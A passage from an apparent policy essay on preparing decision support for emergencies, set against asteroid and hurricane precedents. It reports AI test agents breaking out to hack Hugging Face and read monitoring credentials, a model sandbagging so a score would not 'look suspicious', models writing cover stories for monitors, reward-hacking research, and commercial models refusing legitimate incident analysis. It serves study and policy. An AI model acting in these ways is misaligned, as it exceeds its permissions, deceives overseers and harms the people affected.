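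Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may prefer a cheque to a shared benefit such as a levee, since voters responded only to relief paid directly to individuals. They consider impatience a less likely explanation, because spending in the year before an election had much the same effect as spending over three years. They also point out that nobody can observe how much worse a disaster would have been without preparation, which makes it harder for politicians to claim credit.

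In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short dispute the conclusion that voters care only about relief. They surveyed about 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran another survey in 2023. When people had to choose, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). Most supported more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes. Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention were as likely to pass as measures on other subjects.

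Both findings could be correct. Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted, while Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters may want prevention but rarely hear about it, whereas relief follows a disaster already in the news. The surveys by Gilens and colleagues did not use random samples, and supporting prevention in a questionnaire is easier than remembering it at an election years later. Healy and Malhotra's examples suggest that public interest can fade quickly. In late 2006, the year after Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their main concern, although the later survey asked for one concern instead of two.

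Neither study covered forecasting teams or data agreements. Politicians probably get even less credit for decision support than for levees, which voters can at least see. A minister who wants to fund it may do better to stress its everyday uses than its value in a disaster that may come after the next election.

### Limits of the comparison

Seven cases are too few to separate the effect of preparation from everything else that differed between them. They come from three countries and cover more than 60 years, and two of them concern the same pandemic. A hurricane forecaster and a bank examiner face such different problems that even a word like "data" can mean very different things in their work.

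The cases are also famous, which probably distorts the comparison. If supervisors quietly prevent a bank failure, few people outside the bank hear of it, so standing capacity may work more often than these cases suggest. Successful improvisation is easier to remember than the many efforts that failed. Some of the most useful accounts come from people who took part, including Ferguson, Brooks-Pollock and colleagues and the British officials who worked with them, all of whom have personal reasons to think their work mattered.

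Hindsight makes it easier to see which part was missing. We now know that the wind carried radioactive material north-west from Fukushima and that a coronavirus, not influenza, caused the pandemic of 2020. Officials at the time had to choose which of many possible dangers to prepare for, and a plan that looks misdirected today may have been sensible then. The times in the table also depend on the starting point chosen. The stress test looks much faster when counted from its announcement than from Lehman's failure.

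The most serious limit is that nobody observed what would have happened otherwise. The inquiry's estimate of the lives an earlier lockdown would have saved comes from a model, and any claim that SPEEDI would have protected evacuees depends on a guess about what ministers would have done with its maps. Molina and Rudik came closest to observing it, because they could compare counties hit by the same hurricane. Researchers cannot do the same for Lehman's failure or the Fukushima accident, each of which happened only once.

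## Where weather and pandemic precedents break down for AI emergencies

An AI emergency would differ from a hurricane or an epidemic in several ways. There are few past cases to learn from, and the danger changes within months. The AI system under investigation may mislead people, and an AI system used for advice may have the same faults. Companies hold most of the evidence, and events may unfold faster than people can analyze them. Some of these differences strengthen the case for preparing early, and others weaken it.

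A small emergency in the summer of 2026 gives some evidence on most of them. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could find and exploit software flaws when the agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete the test.

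### Few past cases to learn from

Hurricane forecasters score hundreds of forecasts a year, and influenza returns every winter. Nobody can build a similar record for catastrophic AI emergencies, and waiting would teach people very little, because a decade without a catastrophe would rule out only very high annual risks. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 26% a year, ten quiet years in a row would still happen about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

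The best reply comes from planetary defence, the work of finding asteroids that might hit the Earth and planning what to do about them. No forecaster has a record of predicting city-destroying impacts either, but astronomers and space agencies still agreed on thresholds. Two bodies set up in 2014 did most of this work: the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories, and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), which links space agencies. Their *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017) presented the thresholds to a United Nations committee.

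| Action | Probability of impact | Time until impact | Size of asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn governments and the public | Above 1% | Any | Over 10 metres |
| Plan for an impact on the ground | Above 10% | Within 20 years | Over 20 metres |
| Plan space missions | Above 1% | Within 50 years | Over 50 metres |

The 1% threshold was a compromise between alarming people too often and warning them too late. The agencies set 20 metres as the minimum asteroid size for planning on the ground after an asteroid about 18 metres wide did surprising damage at Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013. They also drew on exercises. SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) describes one from 2014 in which the players had about seven years to deflect an imaginary asteroid.

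An earlier exercise had shown why such rules were necessary. In December 2008 the US Air Force gave 27 government specialists two versions of an asteroid threat, one with 72 hours' warning and the other with seven years'. According to its *Natural Impact Hazard (Asteroid Strike) Interagency Deliberate Planning Exercise After Action Report* (2008), the players could not agree on which agency should lead a deflection. They wanted formal rules for notification and a "National Decision Support System" to combine the separate models of impact, damage and evacuation. They also thought existing procedures would probably work much less well if adapted during an emergency than if adapted in advance.

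### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The thresholds had their first real use in January 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and a month later the probability that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%. IAWN's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025) estimated that the asteroid was 40–90 metres wide and could cause blast damage up to 50 kilometres away. The UN's space office sent this notification to its member states.

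| Date in 2025 | Probability of impact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | The probability passes the agreed threshold |
| 29 January | 1.3% | IAWN issues its first formal notification |
| 18 February | 3.1% | The probability peaks |
| 19 February | 1.5% | New observations halve it |
| 20 February | 0.28% | It falls below the threshold |
| 23 February | 0.004% | IAWN prepares an all-clear, issued the next day |

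The figures come from IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). The impact probability more than doubled in three weeks. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) explained that such a rise was expected, but an official who saw it might have concluded that the danger was growing.

Suppose the asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 80 times as long as the Earth is wide, with every point equally likely. The chance of a hit is 1 in 80, or about 1.3%. If new observations shorten the line to 32 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 1 in 32, or 3.1%. Once the observations show that the Earth is off the line, the chance drops almost to zero.

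According to IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* (2025), the committee also decided early in February that it would next notify governments if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid faded from view around April. Governments could therefore expect to hear from the network under set conditions, regardless of news coverage.

The threshold for planning space missions worked less smoothly, because it applied only to asteroids over 50 metres and nobody yet knew the size of this one. On 31 January SMPAG's steering committee agreed it was too early to begin. Observations by the James Webb Space Telescope later showed that the asteroid was about 60 metres wide, which is above the threshold. The delay could have been harmful if the asteroid had been on course to hit. Planetary defence experts thought even eight years was too short to prepare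 a deflection mission, according to Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all*.

Planetary defence shows that organisations can agree on thresholds, contacts and procedures without a record of disasters, and that these can work the first time anyone needs them. It is less useful for estimating the probability of an AI emergency. Astronomers lack a record of impacts, but they constantly check their predictions of where asteroids will be against new observations, and observers submitted more than 44 million of these in 2024. No comparable calculation yields a 1% chance of losing control of an AI system.

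A threshold for AI might therefore have to depend on an observable event, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission. Sabin reports that OpenAI's staff had seen agents do this about a month before the first security alert. The company later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Minor incidents like these also happen often enough for people to learn from them.

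### Capabilities that change within months

Hurricane physics hasn't changed since 1970, so decades of old data are still useful for training a new weather model. Evidence about AI systems goes out of date much faster. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking, contains 898 tasks based on real software vulnerabilities. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes results from May 2026 in which GPT-5.4 solved 54 of the tasks and its successor, GPT-5.5, solved 120. Progress was also uneven, with Claude Opus 4.7 solving fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6.

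A model can also change a lot while its developer trains it, so test results from an early version may not apply to the finished one. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, compares current testing with inspecting a computer chip only when it leaves the factory, and notes that AI companies release new systems about every six months. Taylor helped set up the US government's AI testing effort in 2023 and now runs an AI company.

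A strong objection to building some tools early is that AI models change. A system that correctly identified dangerous behaviour in models released in spring might miss it in those released in autumn, and users would not know until it failed. Epidemic forecasters had a similar problem when new coronavirus variants spread and their case forecasts failed.

However, some preparations stay useful much longer than others. A threshold written in 2017 worked for an asteroid that nobody had yet discovered, because it referred to the size of the danger and the chance of an impact rather than to any particular telescope. The National Hurricane Center regularly replaces its models but scores them all in much the same way. An AI threshold based on a benchmark score might need revising every few months, whereas one based on unauthorised access to another company's servers could last for years.

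### A system that may mislead investigators

An AI system might behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, and its developer may have a financial reason to present the results favourably. Storms, by contrast, do not react to forecasts, and people in an epidemic do react but seldom try to deceive the forecaster.

The effect on a reassuring test result can be large. Suppose that a safe model always passes the investigators' test, and that they think a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous.

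| Chance that a dangerous model passes | Chance that a model which passed is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.90) = 1.1% |
| 90% | 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.90) = 9.1% |

In the first case, the test removes most of the doubt. In the second, the dangerous model usually detects the test and behaves safely, so investigators learn almost nothing from a pass.

There is some direct evidence of such behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an example published by Anthropic, in which one of its Mythos models gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), researchers say that the most advanced internal models sometimes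 hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This evidence is weaker because the sources are unnamed and the article gives no transcripts or rates.

Weather and epidemics are poor precedents for emergencies in which an AI system may mislead investigators, but other crises involved people with reasons to mislead. In 2009 American regulators did not take banks' loss estimates on trust, and in 1962 photo interpreters could identify Soviet missiles in Cuba without relying on what Soviet diplomats said. Investigators of an AI system could similarly use network records that the system cannot change.

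Even those records need protection. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems as well as Hugging Face's, and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. An agent that wanted to hide its activity might use such credentials to interfere with the monitoring.

### An adviser with the same fault

In an AI emergency, officials would probably use other AI models to help analyse what was happening. Some of these models might come from the developer whose system was causing the emergency, and most would have had similar training. If that training produced a fault in one system, the models used for the analysis might have it too.

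Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research studied a fault that would be especially harmful in an adviser. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways to do a task, and an automated grader scores the results. The model may learn to do what its developers want or to do whatever earns a good score. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

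The researchers separated them by changing what a model believed. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and used them to train two copies of the same model. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. They then measured

gap = (rate of dishonesty when the grader rewards finishing the task) − (rate of dishonesty when the grader rewards honesty)

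A model that follows its developers' wishes would have a negative gap, because they want honesty in the first case and a finished task in the second. A large positive gap means the model follows the grader.

In the main honesty test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool that it needed to finish its programming task. Højmark and colleagues gave this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved early and late in one training run.

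| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before it read any of the documents. It became honest mainly when it learned that the grader wanted honesty. The early version broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports.

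The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, later versions followed the grader's preferences more closely than earlier ones when those preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional European law. Behavior changed much less between versions when the conflict did not involve the grader. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

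These results show that reinforcement learning can increase a model's tendency to please a grader, but not how common the fault is in the models that officials would use. The main evidence comes from one training run without safety training, and most of the tasks were short. Nobody tested whether the models gave worse advice in a crisis. Still, an AI adviser with this fault might tell a frightened minister, or a company that wanted to keep its product online, whatever seemed most likely to please them.

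One reply is to consult several independent models. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) did something similar for the asteroid 2024 YR4, when three centres calculated its orbit and compared their results to find out why they differed. Several observatories also tracked the asteroid, so an error at one telescope could not mislead everyone.

The benefit depends on how independent the models' errors are. If each of three models independently has a 10% chance of missing a problem, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance that a shared fault makes all of them miss it, the figure rises to about 5.1%, and adding a fourth model barely lowers it.

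AI models from different developers are probably somewhere between these cases. Højmark and colleagues studied an OpenAI model and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained both in a way that led them to cheat on programming tests. In a test of programming style, the average gap in favour of the grader widened for both models, from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi.

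A second model can also be useful when the first refuses a task. Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse the intrusion, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved malicious software. The company then turned to GLM, a Chinese model, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

Human checks are another partial remedy, and they work best on claims that are easier to check than to produce. Taylor's example is mathematical proofs written so that a computer can verify them in minutes. When an adviser traces an attack to a particular server, it can cite the relevant log entries for an engineer to read. The engineer has much less to check if the adviser predicts that a model will not attack again.

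### Evidence inside companies

Astronomers share asteroid observations so openly that players in the 2008 exercise expected the public to hear of a threat before the president did. In an AI emergency, the government might be among the last to know. More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely, and some thought all training of new models should stop.

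Outsiders can see some of this power. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach, the main cause was a research model available only inside the company.

Testing models shortly before release would miss any that a company keeps for itself. In August, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for programming and producing data, and which it had no plans to release. The company said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to sell, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

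The employees' fears are harder to assess than the models' existence, because outsiders cannot examine the internal tests or tell how widely colleagues share these views. But the companies did not dismiss the problem in their replies to Mills. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could delay releases.

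Developers share some of this evidence voluntarily. OpenAI gave Apollo's researchers access to unfinished versions of o3, and its report on the breach describes warnings the company missed. Some epidemic data were also not public at first, but British modellers soon obtained much of what they needed by contract.

A company in an AI emergency may be less willing to cooperate than a health agency in a pandemic, because its records could be used against it. Within weeks of the breach, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. Taylor recalls that the government's testing team in 2023 had neither the money nor the access to work inside the leading companies. If outsiders first ask for access during an emergency, the company's lawyers may spend days deciding what to hand over.

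### Hours of warning

Analysis can affect a decision only if it arrives in time for someone to act on it:

warning time > time to analyse + time to decide + time to act

Eight years was too short to deflect the asteroid 2024 YR4 because building and flying a deflection mission takes so long. A hurricane warning gives people only about 36 hours, but a forecast takes about three hours and many people can evacuate in a day. In an AI emergency, the action, such as switching off a set of computers, might take minutes, so the analysis and the decision are likely to take most of the time.

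| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff see agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its account without knowing which model was responsible |
| 19 July | Agents gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems |
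| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

OpenAI had less than three weeks between the alert and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). That would have been ample time to stop a test, but the staff on duty decided stopping was unnecessary. They had a warning, but they probably most needed a rule for when to stop.

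After the intrusion, the agents acted faster than the two companies could analyze what had happened. Taylor reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. Hugging Face had records of the intruder's actions and OpenAI had records of its agents' actions, but neither company could identify the source from its own records alone. If they had compared records sooner, OpenAI might have stopped the agents before they broke into its own systems on 19 July.

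AI can speed up some of this work. Hugging Face relied largely on its own AI to detect and reconstruct the attack. But faster analysis doesn't give analysts access to another company's records, and officials can't assume they will have an answer before they have to act.

They can respond by taking the less disruptive, reversible steps first. Stopping a test for a day does little harm compared with an attack on another company, so by the cost-loss rule even a small probability of an attack would justify a pause. Withdrawing a public product is far more disruptive, as the June order on Anthropic's models showed, and needs better evidence. Players in the asteroid exercise had a similar problem, because local authorities needed to order evacuations before anyone knew exactly where the asteroid would fall.

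### Ranking the differences

The table ranks these differences roughly by how much they should affect a decision about whether to prepare early. The ranking is based partly on the rule for building early, which weighs the expected benefit of having capacity ready against the cost of building and maintaining it.

| Difference | Effect on the case for early preparation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Strengthens it | Improvised answers may come too late, so having answers early avoids more loss |
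| Access | Strengthens it | Companies must consent, and may be least willing during a crisis |
| Stability | Weakens it, mainly for models and software | Tools need frequent replacement, which raises the cost of upkeep |
| Strategy | Changes what to prepare | Investigators need evidence that an AI system cannot alter |
| Shared faults | Changes what to prepare | Officials need several tested advisers and ways to check them |
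| Feedback | Weakens it slightly | Planners cannot easily tell whether a tool would fit the crisis, but waiting would not help much |

Speed and access come first partly because problems with one worsen the other. Delays in sharing evidence leave less time for analysis, and a company under pressure has less time to negotiate. Concerns about stability are a serious objection to stockpiling finished tools, but modellers have often adapted existing software within days, so a government loses relatively little by leaving some of that work until later.

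Speed justifies preparing decision support only up to a point. If an attack did all its damage in ten minutes, no minister could use even an excellent adviser, and only automatic safeguards would help. The ranking also relies heavily on the Hugging Face breach. In an emergency that built up over several months, there would be time to negotiate access and adapt tools, so the case for preparing early would be weaker.

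## What can be prepared for an AI emergency and what can wait

An agreement that opens a company's records to investigators may take a long time to negotiate but can last for years, while software for analysing an AI emergency may be out of date within months. This suggests a government should start with the agreement. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* gives another reason to leave much of the software until later: AI may soon be able to build it.

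### Why the software may be quick to build

Around 2024 the main obstacle to useful epistemic AI was weak underlying models. By 2026 the models were good enough for many tools, but few people had put serious work into building those tools, and this had become the main obstacle. Forethought expects it to shrink as AI takes over more of the programming, product design and experiment planning. Anyone with enough computing power could then build strong tools quickly.

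Computing power would become a bottleneck. Trust would too, because a good tool is useless if the right people ignore it. The hardest problem may be ground truth, an independent way to tell whether an answer is right. AI became good at programming partly because developers can check whether a program works. Forecasts are easy to check once the outcome is known. But it is much harder to tell whether an explanation of a confusing incident has clarified it or merely satisfied the reader.

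Suppose five engineers would need a year to build a tool for reading an AI company's logs, and a year from now AI could build a better one in a week. A government that started now would get little use from its tool before replacing it. But if lawyers need a year to negotiate access to the logs, they will probably need a year whenever they start. Forethought similarly recommends collecting data on human judgement now, because such work happens at human speed and extra AI labour may not shorten it.

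This argument depends on a prediction about automated research, and an emergency could come before that prediction comes true. A sensible precaution is to keep a simple version of each tool, built on commercial models, and to spend little on refining it. Forethought does not recommend that everyone wait until tools are trivially cheap, and like Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, it thinks the order in which capabilities arrive may matter. A government that plans to build late must also reserve computing power in advance, or it may have to ask the company it is investigating for some.

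### Two warnings and a reason to agree early

Forethought warns first that a powerful tool might steer people away from the truth without anyone noticing. Suppose officials rate an assistant's briefings after each drill, and its developers train it on the ratings. If tired officials prefer short, confident briefings, the assistant may learn to leave out uncertainties. Having another AI check the assistant doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to make sure that the checker's errors shrink from one generation of systems to the next.

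Some tests can partly show whether an AI adviser is trustworthy. In Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), Lukas Finnveden suggests measuring whether an AI contradicts itself when talking to different audiences, or becomes evasive on subjects where its developer has a commercial interest. For an emergency adviser, testers could submit the same evidence twice and change only the name of the company involved. Finnveden also suggests checking whether people answer questions on a subject better or worse after discussing it with the AI.

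The second warning is that people may keep trusting the wrong tool. A mediocre assistant that arrives first may win users, and its popularity may persuade others to trust it. It may also recommend itself over its rivals. A ministry that had used one company's assistant for three years would struggle to work without it when that company's models came under suspicion. Forethought proposes making tools open to inspection and having organisations with better incentives publish evaluations of them, which costs less than building rival tools.

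This warning seems to conflict with the advice to get people using tools early. Forethought replies that some tool will have the advantage of being first anyway, and that if careful developers hold back, careless ones may gain that advantage. This is reasonable but incomplete, because a government can also make a tool easier to replace. The National Hurricane Center's steady scoring of its models has this effect, since its forecasters never have to defend a particular model out of loyalty.

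Timing also affects whether people will accept a method. Finnveden argues that people may support a new way of finding the truth while they expect it to confirm what they believe, and oppose it once they learn it will contradict them. He offers this as a plausible argument, without experiments. The dispute over Fable 5 fits it fairly well. By the time Anthropic helped draft a severity scale for jailbreaks, both sides had taken public positions, and anyone could work out whom a given rule would favour. They might have agreed more easily in May.

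### How good AI forecasting is in late 2026

Forecasting has better evidence of its quality than any other kind of epistemic AI. According to Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), an AI forecaster is usually a commercial model inside a program that guides it through a long research process before it gives a probability.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI forecasting systems with superforecasters, people who have shown unusual skill at predicting events. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best specialised AI systems score 68.8. Ordinary people average 62.8, and general-purpose models with no special tuning score just over 61.

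A forecaster who was always certain and always right would score 100, and one who answered 50% to everything would score 50. These figures fit the formula

score = 100 × (1 − √B)

where B is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 68.9 corresponds to a typical error of about 31 percentage points, so even the best forecasters are a long way from perfect.

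The gap between AI and superforecasters closed quickly. In April 2026 the best AI's average squared error on questions from prediction platforms was about 0.059, compared with 0.039 for superforecasters, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July one system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

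However, the human forecasts date from 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and therefore competes with AI, objects in *Not So Fast* that the people in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. Its forecasters normally work in teams and update their answers regularly, which earlier trials found to be more accurate.

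Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a fairer contest in which professional forecasters and AI "bots" answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. The table gives the average score of a team of leading bots against a team of ten professionals. Zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
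|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The newest result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The professionals' 0.26-point lead is far too small to show that they were really better, though four of them individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the ten best, so an official who wants a second opinion should consult a few well-tested systems and ignore the rest.

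### Questions that remain untested

These contests are less informative about the questions officials would ask in an AI emergency, partly because many AI forecasters can look up a market's estimate. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, including the superforecasters' median. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of them did worse than the market price they were given, and that none reliably did better after allowing for the number of tests. In an emergency, a danger that one company discovered that morning will not have a useful market price.

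Officials would also need conditional forecasts, such as how likely an attack is if a model stays online. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI was significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) cites conversations with experts there who still thought AI was less accurate than superforecasters. A new benchmark should give a better measure within a few months.

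Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what a decision would cause. Governments will tend to withdraw the most dangerous models, so withdrawn models may be linked to more attacks than those left online, even though withdrawing them made attacks less likely. The institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to test whether AI can tell causation from correlation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, which they cannot do with a real emergency.

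Forecasters have also struggled to predict AI progress itself. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. A mathematician at Anthropic has since proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with an unreleased version of Claude. A single surprise proves little, since things with a 5% chance do happen, but Alexander reports that forecasters have underestimated AI every year.

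When an enormous loss is possible, officials may also need to tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance. Out of 100 events, about one would happen at 1% and about five at 5%, and luck could easily hide a difference that small. A tournament with about 100 questions across all subjects therefore cannot show whether a forecaster is reliable in this range.

Speed is one clear advantage of AI forecasters in an emergency. De Neufville, a skilled forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He also thinks a probability alone is of little use to decision-makers, who need to know why an event is likely and what would change that. An AI can answer many of these questions on a Saturday night, when a panel of human forecasters would be hard to assemble.

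### What to prepare, part by part

The table applies the six parts of decision support to an AI emergency. The lifetimes in the last column are rough estimates.

| Part | What to prepare now | In use | How soon it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Contracts for access to developers' logs and test results | Investigators open a protected copy within hours | Contracts last years, file formats perhaps one |
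| Models | A simple assistant, test cases and reserved computing power | The assistant drafts a timeline with links to the evidence | Months for the assistant, longer for the test cases |
| Trained people | An on-call team that has worked with each developer | Testers try to repeat the developer's finding overnight | A year or two without practice |
| Track record | Scored forecasts about AI incidents | An adviser's past errors appear beside its new estimate | Months for one AI system, years for the archive |
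| Channel | Named contacts and a list of who may decide what | One call reaches someone with authority to act | With each reorganisation |
| Decision threshold | Events that trigger agreed, reversible steps | Officials take the first step without a debate | Years, if it refers to events and not benchmark scores |

Contracts should also specify how to preserve evidence. Brennen (2026) presented a set of slides, *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, for In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies. The slides recommend instructions on the chain of custody (a record of who has held the affected systems and data), written procedures for reproducing an incident, and guidance on when to keep watching a system and when to stop it.

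The test cases can be reused as assistants are replaced. Officials could record the evidence available at each stage of a real incident, such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and the conclusions investigators eventually reached. They could then give the early evidence to a new assistant and compare its conclusions with the investigators'. The assistant may already know the outcome of a famous case from its training, so some cases should come from unpublished drills.

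A track record is harder to keep because developers replace their models often. If an agency asked 20 questions a week about minor incidents, a system in service for six months would answer about 520. That would be enough to identify a poor forecaster, but not to judge a system's estimates of very rare events. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) offers a possible format. It publishes probabilities from experts, a forecasting community and three AI companies' systems, along with the systems' reasons, and tracks which questions have been settled. An agency could do the same for questions about AI incidents and keep the sensitive ones secret until they were safe to publish.

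People need drills partly because they learn from making forecasts themselves. Harford compares asking an AI for a forecast to asking it for an essay, because either way the person who asks misses the thinking. An official who has argued through a scenario with testers and company engineers will probably ask better questions in a real emergency.

### What existing plans provide

Governments and research organisations have written a lot about how to respond to AI emergencies, but less about how officials would work out what was happening. The RAND report on loss of control divides the task into detection, escalation and containment. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on what counts as loss of control. They also want developers to train staff to escalate incidents, and governments to protect whistleblowers and consider making reporting compulsory. They warn that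 containment may fail if an AI gains control over significant resources before anyone notices. These proposals would get evidence to governments sooner, but officials would still have to interpret it.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives analysis a larger place. It recommends making CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, the main source of technical expertise and the lead agency on AI risks, and funding it adequately. It also recommends contingency plans for specific scenarios, regular exercises with companies, a review after each incident, and a plan for compulsory testing and information-sharing in case voluntary arrangements fail. Much of this depends on CAISI, which had a small budget and repeated changes of leadership over the following year.

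The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent body, is working on guidance for responders. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop in May 2026, proposes separating attacks on AI systems from harm caused by their misuse or malfunction. NIST plans to update its cybersecurity guidance for the first category and write new recommendations for the second. The new recommendations may matter more, since an In-Q-Tel study of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 found that 95% involved no attacker.

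The working definition of the second category covers only incidents in which an AI system "caused harm". A developer who finds a dangerous ability before anyone has used it would therefore have no incident to report, even though analysis could do the most good at that stage. In-Q-Tel's own definition includes potential harm, so it would be a better basis for deciding when to call in analysts.

China has made AI part of a much broader emergency system. Its 2025 national emergency plan covers natural disasters, accidents, public health and social security, and counts cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents as accidents. Its September 2025 guide for generative AI services sorts incidents into ten categories and ranks their severity partly by the importance of the affected services and data, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service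 security incidents* (2025). China therefore has at least part of the common scale that American officials lacked in June 2026, but a scale based on affected services and business losses may not suit a capability that nobody has yet misused.

China also uses AI for analysis in ordinary emergencies. Its emergency management ministry applies a model called Jiu'an to workplace safety and disaster response. Jiang's *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model* (2025) reports that a ministry official described Jiu'an as the "intelligent brain" of the national command headquarters. That description doesn't show that Jiu'an improves decisions, but routine use would give staff practice with an AI adviser. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) reports a wider shift towards prevention.

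CNAS's proposals and China's headquarters therefore provide most fully for analysis. None of the main American recommendations includes scoring the advice afterwards, although CNAS's reviews of past incidents would be a natural place to do it.

### A warning on Friday and advice by Sunday

Suppose a developer tells the government at 5 p.m. on a Friday that a model it released nine days ago can plan and carry out an attack on the control systems of water treatment plants. The developer's testers got the model to do this in three of 20 attempts. They don't yet know whether an outsider could get the same result or whether older models can also do it. Officials must advise a minister by 6 p.m. on Sunday.

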